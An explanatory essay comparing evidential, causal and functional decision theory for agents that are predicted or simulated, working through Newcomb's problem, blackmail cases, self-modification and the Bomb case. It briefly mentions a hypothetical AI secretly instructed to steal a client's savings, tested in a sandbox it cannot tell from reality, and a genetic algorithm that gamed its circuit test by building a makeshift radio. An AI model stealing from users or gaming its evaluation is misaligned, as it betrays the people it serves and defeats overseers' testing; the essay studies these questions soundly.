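# Decision theory for agents that are simulated, predicted and able to reason about their own algorithm

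## What it means for an agent to be predicted, copied or simulated

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it is uncertain what each will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent chooses that option. Philosophers have disagreed since the late 1960s about what "if the agent chooses that option" means. The disagreement rarely makes a difference in everyday choices, but it can when someone else has worked out what the agent will do and acted on the result, which is easy to do when the agent is software.

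An AI agent's source code determines its behaviour, so anyone who has the code can reason about it or run a copy in an artificial environment. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) starts from this observation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) lists other things that can be done to an AI but hardly ever to a person, such as running several copies of it or erasing its memory. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) give a commercial example in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Alice is thinking of letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings, but suspects that the company has instructed it to steal them. The company shares part of the code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to test the AI in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the real world. The example assumes that the AI either cannot tell the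 test from the real thing or cannot act on the difference. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents will condition their play on each other's source code.

A simulator that has an agent's code can still forecast wrongly, because the test run and the real run may differ if the agent uses randomness that the simulator cannot reproduce. Still, people are much harder to predict than programs. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating that person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. He thinks moderately good prediction is feasible now, from facts such as a person's education and medical history.

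### Copies, simulations, predictors and correlates

A copy of an agent is another system that computes the same decision function, the rule that maps beliefs and goals to an action. Two servers running the same deterministic program on the same input are copies, even if their hardware and histories differ. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare copies to two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, that both compute 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, though neither influences the other.

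A simulation, such as Alice's sandbox test, is a run of the agent's algorithm, or of a close stand-in, on inputs that someone else has chosen. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis treated simulation as the prime example of prediction. The predictor builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watches what it does. Lewis allowed the replica to be a poor one, and to be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus.

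A predictor is any process that forms an expectation of what the agent will do and acts on that expectation, whatever its method or accuracy. Some predictors run simulations and others don't. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine programmers who know an AI's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Lewis pointed out that a prediction could be made at the same time as the choice or even after it, as long as the choice doesn't affect the prediction.

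A mere statistical correlate varies with something about the agent but doesn't track how the agent decides. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You face two boxes, set out by a being that you are extremely confident can predict your choices. One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The being has already put $1,000,000 in it if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. You can now take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").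 In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both maximise expected utility, and they differ only in the probability they use:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of an outcome. P(o | a) is the probability of o conditional on learning that you take action a. P(o | do(a)) is its probability when an outside intervention sets your action to a and changes nothing else except what that action causes. Lewis's version of the causal rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on your act. It gives the same verdict in Newcomb's problem.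 In statistical terms, Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, EDT uses the average utility of the people who in fact do a, while CDT uses the average utility there would be if everyone had to do a.

For EDT the numbers are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. CDT treats the probability p that the opaque box is full as fixed, because the predictor has already made its prediction. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

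One-boxers argue that people who choose as they do mostly leave with a million dollars. Causal decision theorists reply that this unusual problem rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who wins the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some of them concede that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, because the disposition causes the favourable prediction, but they still hold that the act itself is irrational. Neal starts from the lack of consensus after 57 years of argument.

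The two rules can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis showed that they recommend different choices once the predictor's average accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the sure prize divided by the value of the uncertain one. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005.

How the predictor works may matter more than how often it is right. Suppose it sorts people into categories and fills the box according to what most people in your category have done. Neal argues that you should then take both boxes, because your choice and the prediction are linked only through background facts that shaped both. In a variant he describes, the predictor makes a single prediction for the whole population, based on whether one-boxers are in the majority. Someone who considers herself typical will still treat her own choice as evidence about the box, so EDT still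 recommends one-boxing. But either everyone finds the million or nobody does, and in both cases two-boxers end up with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can no longer defend their choice by pointing to better results.

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion when the predictor simulates your thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious and its experience is just like yours, you cannot tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated participant's choice causes the box to be full or empty, so even CDT can favour one-boxing. Suppose you care only about the real participant's winnings and assign probability s to being the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 with probability s and forgoes $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so it is the better choice once s exceeds about one in a thousand. This argument depends on the simulated participant caring what the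 real one receives, which a purely selfish simulation might not do.

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

A copy can take the predictor's place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players, unable to communicate, each choose to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with your own first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
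| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players are the same deterministic program, and each knows this. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it defects, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent recognizes that the two choices will match, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

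Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictive process. The payoff matrix supports him, since defecting adds 1 to your payoff whatever the other player does, like the sure $1,000, and the other's cooperation adds 2, like the million. The ratio r is therefore 1/2, and Lewis's threshold is 0.75. Against an opponent who matches your choice 90% of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. At 80%, it is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Below 75%, EDT also recommends defecting, so a loose resemblance between the players isn't enough for it to recommend cooperation with these payoffs.

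Lewis would defect however alike the two players were, because his choice has no effect on the other's. Soares and Fallenstein object that his reasoning gives weight to the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, which identical programs can never reach. They also describe a CDT agent that can rewrite itself just before someone copies it. It makes itself a cooperator, since it will then get 2 instead of 1. Offered the same rewrite just after the copying, it refuses. A causal decision theorist can answer that the early rewrite causes both twins to cooperate, while the late one changes only one of them. That position is consistent, but it leaves twins who missed the early chance with 1 each.

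### Correlation without prediction

The smoking lesion problem, which is often discussed in this literature, involves no predictor. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of everyone else gets. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT assigns an expected value of $990,000 to refraining and $11,000 to smoking, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. EDT therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion and will probably get cancer. CDT recommends smoking. Sjölander classes the case as ordinary confounding, which in statistics means that a common cause makes two things vary together.

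Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. The lesion works through your desire to smoke, which you can notice (the "tickle") before you decide. After that, smoking gives you no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits it. Neal answers with a version in which everyone wants to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so no tickle comes before the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares, themselves critics of EDT, call the original problem badly confused and recommend dropping it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that worries them would not exist.

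The example has faults, but it shows that accuracy figures leave out how a prediction is made. A 99% correlation can come from a process that models your reasoning or from one that has nothing to do with it, and EDT's formula gives the same values in both cases.

### Options that a deterministic agent cannot take

A program whose entire text is "return 2" cannot return 1, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. A million-line program that carefully compares its options and then returns 2 cannot return 1 either. Its code and input logically determine its output, even if nobody knows the output until the program has run. To choose well, the program must evaluate what would happen if it took each option, even though it is logically impossible for it to take any option except the one it will choose.

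A conditional with a logically impossible "if" part, such as "if this program returned 1", is a counterlogical. (Philosophers use the wider term "counterpossible" for conditionals whose "if" part is impossible in any sense.) The two formulas above handle such conditionals badly. EDT uses P(o | a), which is P(o and a) divided by P(a), so it divides by zero when the agent is certain not to take the action. A little noise makes P(a) nonzero, but the result can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the better option only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. Conditional on taking that option, the agent is damaged and should pay for a repair, so the better option looks worse. CDT avoids the division by intervening on the physical action and leaving the program unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159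 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

Classical logic doesn't help, because in it a contradiction implies everything. If A and not-A both hold, then "A or B" is true for any B, because A is true. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. If we suppose that the program that returns 2 returns 1, then it both does and does not return 1, and we can derive that its owner receives a million dollars and also that its owner receives nothing. The usual treatment of "would" conditionals doesn't help either. On Robert Stalnaker's account, such a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the nearest possible world where its "if" part holds, and automatically true if there is no such world, so every counterlogical comes out true.

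An agent that trusted such conditionals could choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always picks Low, although the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Suppose a procedure searches for the program's best option by looking for proofs of the form "if the program picks this, the payoff is that". Because the procedure can prove that the program does not pick Medium, it can also prove that if the program picks Medium, the payoff is 3. It may then report Medium as the best choice.

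Some logicians reject the rule that causes the problem, which is that a contradiction implies everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) surveys logics without this rule. Any such logic counts as paraconsistent, and these logics differ widely in what they put in the rule's place. Rejecting the rule blocks the absurd inferences, but it doesn't settle which conclusions an agent should draw from the supposition that its own program returns 1.

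A decision theory for agents that are predicted, copied or simulated must identify which things in the world depend on the decision. It must also evaluate counterlogicals, which means saying what those things would be like if the algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the function that it and its copies compute, needs both. Either task can be difficult when the other is not. An agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy already knows what depends on its decision, but it still has to reason from an impossible supposition. An agent facing a predictor of unknown design cannot apply such reasoning, however good it is at it, until it knows whether the predictor ran its code or only looked up its category.

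## Cases in which an opponent profits from the agent's decision theory

Newcomb's predictor gives money away and gains nothing, but a predictor with worse motives could use the same skill to extract money from an agent whose way of making decisions it understood. Soares and Fallenstein analyze three such cases, each involving the same AI agent and researcher. The agent has grown rich on the stock market and wants to keep its money. The researcher has a reputation for honesty and can use the agent's source code to predict perfectly what it will do in a simple situation.

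### Evidential blackmail

Rumours are going round about the head of a company in which the agent has invested. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and then predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a particular message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Otherwise the researcher sends nothing. The message truthfully describes this whole procedure and asks for the $100 million.

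An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only the $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

To see what this costs, we have to include the cases in which no message arrives:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
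|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that would pay** | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| **Agent that would refuse** | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The payer's expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, and the refuser's is 0.004 × $150 million. Both run the same risk of a scandal, but the payer also hands over $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. A CDT agent refuses because paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

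Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a termite infestation in place of the scandal and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They use it to test the standard defences of EDT. The tickle defence fails because, given the letter, paying is evidence that there is no infestation, even for an agent with perfect self-knowledge, so the agent still pays. Another defence, Richard Jeffrey's ratification, allows only options that still look best to an agent who expects to choose them, and paying meets this condition. By their account, the agent refuses only if it initially assigns probability zero to paying, so that EDT cannot evaluate paying at all.

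### Counterfactual blackmail

The second case is aimed at CDT. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million transfer from the agent during that day can stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

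Once the virus has been released, a CDT agent takes that as given, compares losing $100 million by paying with losing at least $150 million by refusing, and pays. The researcher can predict this from the agent's code, and releases the virus for that reason. An agent whose code led it to refuse would never receive the demand and would lose nothing. EDT does no better, because an agent that has already seen the virus learns nothing good from its own refusal.

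Refusing to pay can be the better policy even when the blackmailer's predictions are imperfect. In a variant from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the demand. Once the error rate exceeds 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average and even FDT recommends paying. The smaller the demand is relative to the threat, the lower the error rate at which paying becomes better. With a demand of $100 million and threatened damage of $150 million, refusing is better until the error rate reaches two in three.

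The case also requires a blackmailer who would hold back if the agent were going to refuse. The agent has no reason to be a refuser if the blackmailer would release the virus regardless. The thought experiment therefore proves that an agent using CDT loses money to a certain kind of opponent. How common such opponents are is an empirical question that reasoning about the example can't answer.

### Retro blackmail and self-modification

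A CDT agent that foresaw counterfactual blackmail would want to change itself. If it expects the researcher to take its code tomorrow, rewriting itself today as an agent that refuses will cause a different prediction and save $100 million. For the same reason, the CDT agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma made itself a cooperator just before someone copied it.

In retro blackmail, the third case, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The virus and the demand are as before. The agent knows all this and can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher takes this into account by working out from the original code whether the agent would modify itself.

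The agent would do best to patch itself so that it refuses, because the researcher would foresee the patch and leave the agent alone. But the researcher's forecast is based on the old code, and in a CDT agent's causal model, nothing the agent does now can affect that forecast. Soares and Fallenstein spell out how the agent would reason. If the researcher has concluded that the agent will patch itself, no virus is coming and the patch is useless. If the researcher has concluded that it won't, the virus is coming, and a patched agent will lose $150 million where an unpatched one would pay $100 million. By this reasoning, the patch never helps and may cost $50 million, so the agent declines it, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus.

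The agent would even pay up to q × $50 million to avoid the patch, where q is the probability it assigns to the virus coming. Soares and Fallenstein note that q can consistently be 1, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch. It would go on to pay the blackmailer another $100 million, and by its own calculation it would have saved $1 million.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will turn itself into an agent that does whatever has the best causal consequences as judged at the moment of rewriting. Researchers call the result "son of CDT". It cooperates with copies made after the rewrite and refuses blackmailers who read its new code, but it still behaves like CDT toward anyone whose predictions come from the old code. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and consider such inconsistency over time rational. Soares and Fallenstein think it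 disqualifies CDT as an account of good decisions, and say that EDT is similarly unstable.

### Leaving the repair to the system

These results bear on the natural objection that programmers needn't settle any of these questions, because a sufficiently intelligent system would notice its bad decisions and correct them.

The agent in retro blackmail knows that the researcher has its code, foresees the loss, and can see that patched agents do better. It still declines the patch because, by its own standard, the patch is a mistake. Greater intelligence would help it apply that standard more accurately but would give it no reason to adopt another. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that getting a system's preferences right is not enough if it evaluates its options wrongly.

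The argument covers only an agent that applies CDT exactly, to every question including the choice of a decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein themselves call such an agent impractical, and use it to show what a system that approximated CDT would be approximating. So an intelligent system would not necessarily repair itself, but it doesn't follow that any particular system would fail to. They also consider having the system work out which decision theory people would want if they had more time to think. Its designers would then have to trust the system with that decision, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone yet understands decision theory well enough to do even this.

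Both of them wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as did Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger writes in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI was interested in the puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination because they mark "holes or anomalies" in the current understanding of good reasoning. He says the purpose was not to program one of these theories into a machine.

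Soares and Fallenstein's own reason is that tests alone cannot justify much confidence in a powerful system. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, had to produce an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They hope that an exact definition of the best decision, even one that no computer could carry out, would give engineers a standard for their practical methods to approximate. Neither reason depends on anyone attempting retro blackmail.

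### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Someone designing an agent that may face counterfactual blackmail will compare an agent that always pays with one that always refuses, and build the one that refuses. CDT also recommends building that agent. It recommends paying only after the virus has appeared.

Soares and Fallenstein propose policy selection as a repair, in which the agent always chooses from its designer's point of view. The agent compares policies, each of which assigns an action to every observation it might make. It chooses the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, then takes the action that policy prescribes for the observation it has actually made. Updating on observations and then picking the best action is itself a policy, so a policy-selecting agent can always imitate an agent that does this, though the reverse isn't true. Policy selection therefore never does worse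 in prior expectation.

The best-known illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver will take you to the city if you will give her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She has no way to make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are safely in the city, CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying has no further benefit. So does EDT, because you already know you are safe, and paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000. Agents who know they would keep the money cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them behind. The policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for the policy of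 not paying.

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure, except that both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. You see both boxes full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate and you would take the $1,000 when the other box is empty, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full earns an average of $990,010, and the policy of taking both earns an average of $11,000.

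Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told, since refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent problem. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a similar case where the experimenters will reveal the opaque box's contents unless you pay them $1. An EDT agent pays because it knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, and that a predictor will have acted on this.

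Policy selection alone does not fully solve the problem. A version of CDT that chooses between policies refuses in counterfactual blackmail but pays in retro blackmail, because it still judges each policy by its causal effects, and today's choice of policy has no causal effect on a forecast made from yesterday's code. To refuse in both, the agent must also suppose that its algorithm gives a different output wherever anyone runs it or reasons about it, which is the counterlogical supposition that FDT and UDT require. Even then, it remains unclear whether the agent should also disregard what it has learned about logic, and what it should do when a better predictor, or an opponent who commits first, leaves it only bad options.

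### Whether predictors merely reward irrationality

Causal decision theorists usually reply that these problems are rigged, because someone can always invent a situation that rewards a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but nobody would take that as a reason to adopt the theory.

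They answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision it expects, not to how the agent reaches it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals.

"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" acknowledges that it cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. The rule mentions only actions, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while agents with other decision theories may escape. Until someone finds a definition of fairness that handles such cases, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is hard to test.

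Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether followers of FDT or CDT do better depends on how we measure success. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a position again. Among people already facing the demand, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT are ruined. If we also count the people the blackmailer leaves alone, followers of FDT do better. Schwarz agrees that the second count is sensible for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but he still thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

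Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. He ends up worse off than a CDT follower in his position, who also exists but stays childless.

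An engineer who wanted an agent that resists blackmail could also keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A proud agent that would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than give in will refuse on purely causal grounds, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. Similarly, a prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will cooperate. This seems to me—

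at least where blackmail is concerned—a simpler remedy than a new decision theory, but it has to be in the original code. A CDT agent that considered acquiring some pride in the middle of retro blackmail would turn it down for the same reason that it turned down the patch.

Pride doesn't change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are common and expect them to become more so as programmers act on predictions of what their AI systems will do, though neither side gives a count.

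### The Bomb case

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would choose Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She erred only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict you again.

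CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. Before the prediction is made, a policy of choosing Right will almost certainly cost $100, while a policy of choosing Left is free but carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that taking Left breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most. The principle applies here because you can see the bomb and so know what each option will bring.

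Defenders of FDT can reply that nearly everyone with a policy of choosing Left finds the box empty and keeps the $100, and that the story describes the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy goes wrong. That is a good reason to want the policy, but less clearly a reason to choose the box with the bomb in it. A defender might add that, since the predictor used a simulation, whoever is looking at the bomb is probably the simulated person, but the case can easily be rewritten with a predictor who uses some other method.

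MacAskill argues that a theory can evaluate different things, including acts, characters and decision procedures, and that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between them when they say that FDT gets the most utility. The best disposition to have may sometimes produce a wrong act. On this view, the blackmail cases and the Bomb case are compatible. The blackmail cases show that an agent is better off being the kind that refuses, and Bomb shows that acting on a beneficial disposition can be terrible for the person who has to do it. The cases conflict only for someone who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, wants a single theory to settle both which agent to be and what to do now.

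### Defences of EDT

A familiar argument for EDT is that agents who follow it end up richer. This is still true in evidential blackmail among agents who receive the message, since those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million. EDT looks worse only when we also count the agents who receive no message. A defender of EDT can therefore reply that an agent must choose from the position it is actually in, as Schwarz says about the $1 demand.

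Another defence concerns Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that it recommends arranging to hear good news instead of making things better. Arif Ahmed replies that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and that EDT does not. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think XOR blackmail still supports Lewis's charge, and they offer another case that supports it and involves no exotic predictor.

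John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, green for heads or red for tails, which matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it shows red in any later round. His captors erase his memory of each round after it ends. John is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees red.

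If he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may have seen red in the first round, in which case the second light is meaningless and the chance is still 90%. Or he may have seen green first and red second, in which case the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. He can't tell which happened, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, because paying is evidence of a lower chance of torture, even though a rigged light has no effect on the coin.

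Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT's defenders can avoid this result. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red "now", he learns only as much about the coin as he would from being told that red appears at least once. On that view, paying is no better news than refusing, and the example fails. Requiring John's choice to be ratifiable would probably also change the verdict.

A more direct repair is to combine EDT with policy selection. Before any message arrives, the agent's policy is not evidence about the scandal, so the agent would compare $100.2 million with $0.6 million and choose to refuse. This gives up part of EDT's appeal, since the agent no longer acts on everything it knows.

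### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to end the stand-off by treating this kind of decision theory as a theory of commitment. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of the work on UDT and FDT first appeared.) Both sides agree that it can be worth binding yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer. Schmied proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver on reaching the city out of loyalty to their past self, even if they feel that keeping the $1,000 would be rational.

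In practice this gives the same recommendations as FDT, including in a tightened version of the Bomb case, where the alternative to the bomb is a few hours of cleaning up glitter. Schmied imagines a person who takes the bomb in tears, wishing that the predictor had not made its one mistake. The essay drops the claim that burning to death is the rational choice. It leaves open whether anyone could really keep a commitment to take the bomb, which Schmied calls an empirical question.

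Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in 2009, objected in the comments below the essay that this concedes too much. One aim of the research was an account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational, and Dai saw no reason to accept that people must make their future selves irrational before anyone has ruled out such an account. Schmied, who partly agrees, prefers a different framing and writes in the essay that this one ultimately fails, because questions about what is real return as soon as someone asks why taking the bomb is correct.

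The proposal also depends on when the agent commits. Schmied argues that people hardly face retro blackmail, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. An AI agent may face it. If someone has kept the agent's original code, a commitment the agent makes today comes too late, on a causal view, to affect what that person predicts from it.

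## How an agent could suppose that its own algorithm gave a different output

To refuse in retro blackmail, an agent must treat a forecast that someone made from its old code as depending on its present decision. A CDT agent imagines a different physical action and works out what that action would cause, so the forecast stays the same. Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize FDT's alternative in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An FDT agent imagines that the mathematical function it computes when it decides had a different output, and works out everything that would then be different, including other people's forecasts.

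### FDT's procedure

The agent needs a probability distribution P and a graph G. P covers ordinary facts, such as whether a box is full, and mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048, where nearly all the probability is on 7336. The arrows in G show which variables depend on which others. One variable, F, stands for the output of the agent's decision function, given its beliefs and observations.

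To evaluate an action, the agent sets F to that action. It follows the arrows leading out of F, recalculates every variable it reaches, and leaves the others as they were. Then it works out the expected utility of the result. It does this for each action and takes the one with the highest figure. In the notation used earlier for CDT, the formula from Yudkowsky and Soares is:

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(Act = a)) × U(o)

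FDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

The "do" operation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. FDT applies it to a graph that also has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence.

F stands for the result of a calculation that the agent is still performing, and the model used in that calculation contains F. The apparent circularity isn't a problem because the agent only needs a name for the result, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

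A CDT agent updates its probabilities on what it sees, whereas an FDT agent keeps its probabilities fixed and uses what it sees to choose which variable to set. In the transparent Newcomb problem, one variable stands for what the agent's decision function returns on seeing a full box, and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. An FDT agent that sees a full box sets the first variable. If it supposes that the function returns "take both" in that case, it must also suppose that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, even though it can see the money.

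### Why the prediction moves and the lesion does not

The arrows leading out of F represent subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They extend this to a predictor with an accurate model of the agent and, to a lesser degree, to one with an imperfect model. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

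In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. Setting F to one-boxing makes the box full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Setting F to two-boxing makes it full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures.

An agent that follows this reasoning will be nearly certain that the box is full, but this gives it no reason to change its mind and take both. To evaluate taking both, it has to set F again, and the prediction changes along with F. The agent regards "I take both boxes and an accurate model of me takes one" as an unlikely result of either choice, but it doesn't believe that its choice sends a signal into the past.

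The smoking lesion needs a different graph. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion works by changing what the agent wants. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and an agent without it slightly dislikes smoking. The lesion therefore determines which of two decision functions controls the agent's body, and the agent can't tell by introspection which one it is running. Take an agent that does have the lesion. Let p be the probability it assigns to having it, and q the probability it assigns to the other function returning "smoke". Its expected utilities are:

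Smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

A 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000, and a 99% chance is worth $990,000. No arrow runs from F to the lesion, so p is the same in both lines and smoking is better by p × $1,000.

The three theories differ in which chances they allow to vary with the choice:

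| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the box is full** | 99% if you one-box, 1% if you two-box | Same either way | 99% if you one-box, 1% if you two-box |
| **Chance of cancer** | 1% if you refrain, 99% if you smoke | Same either way | Same either way |

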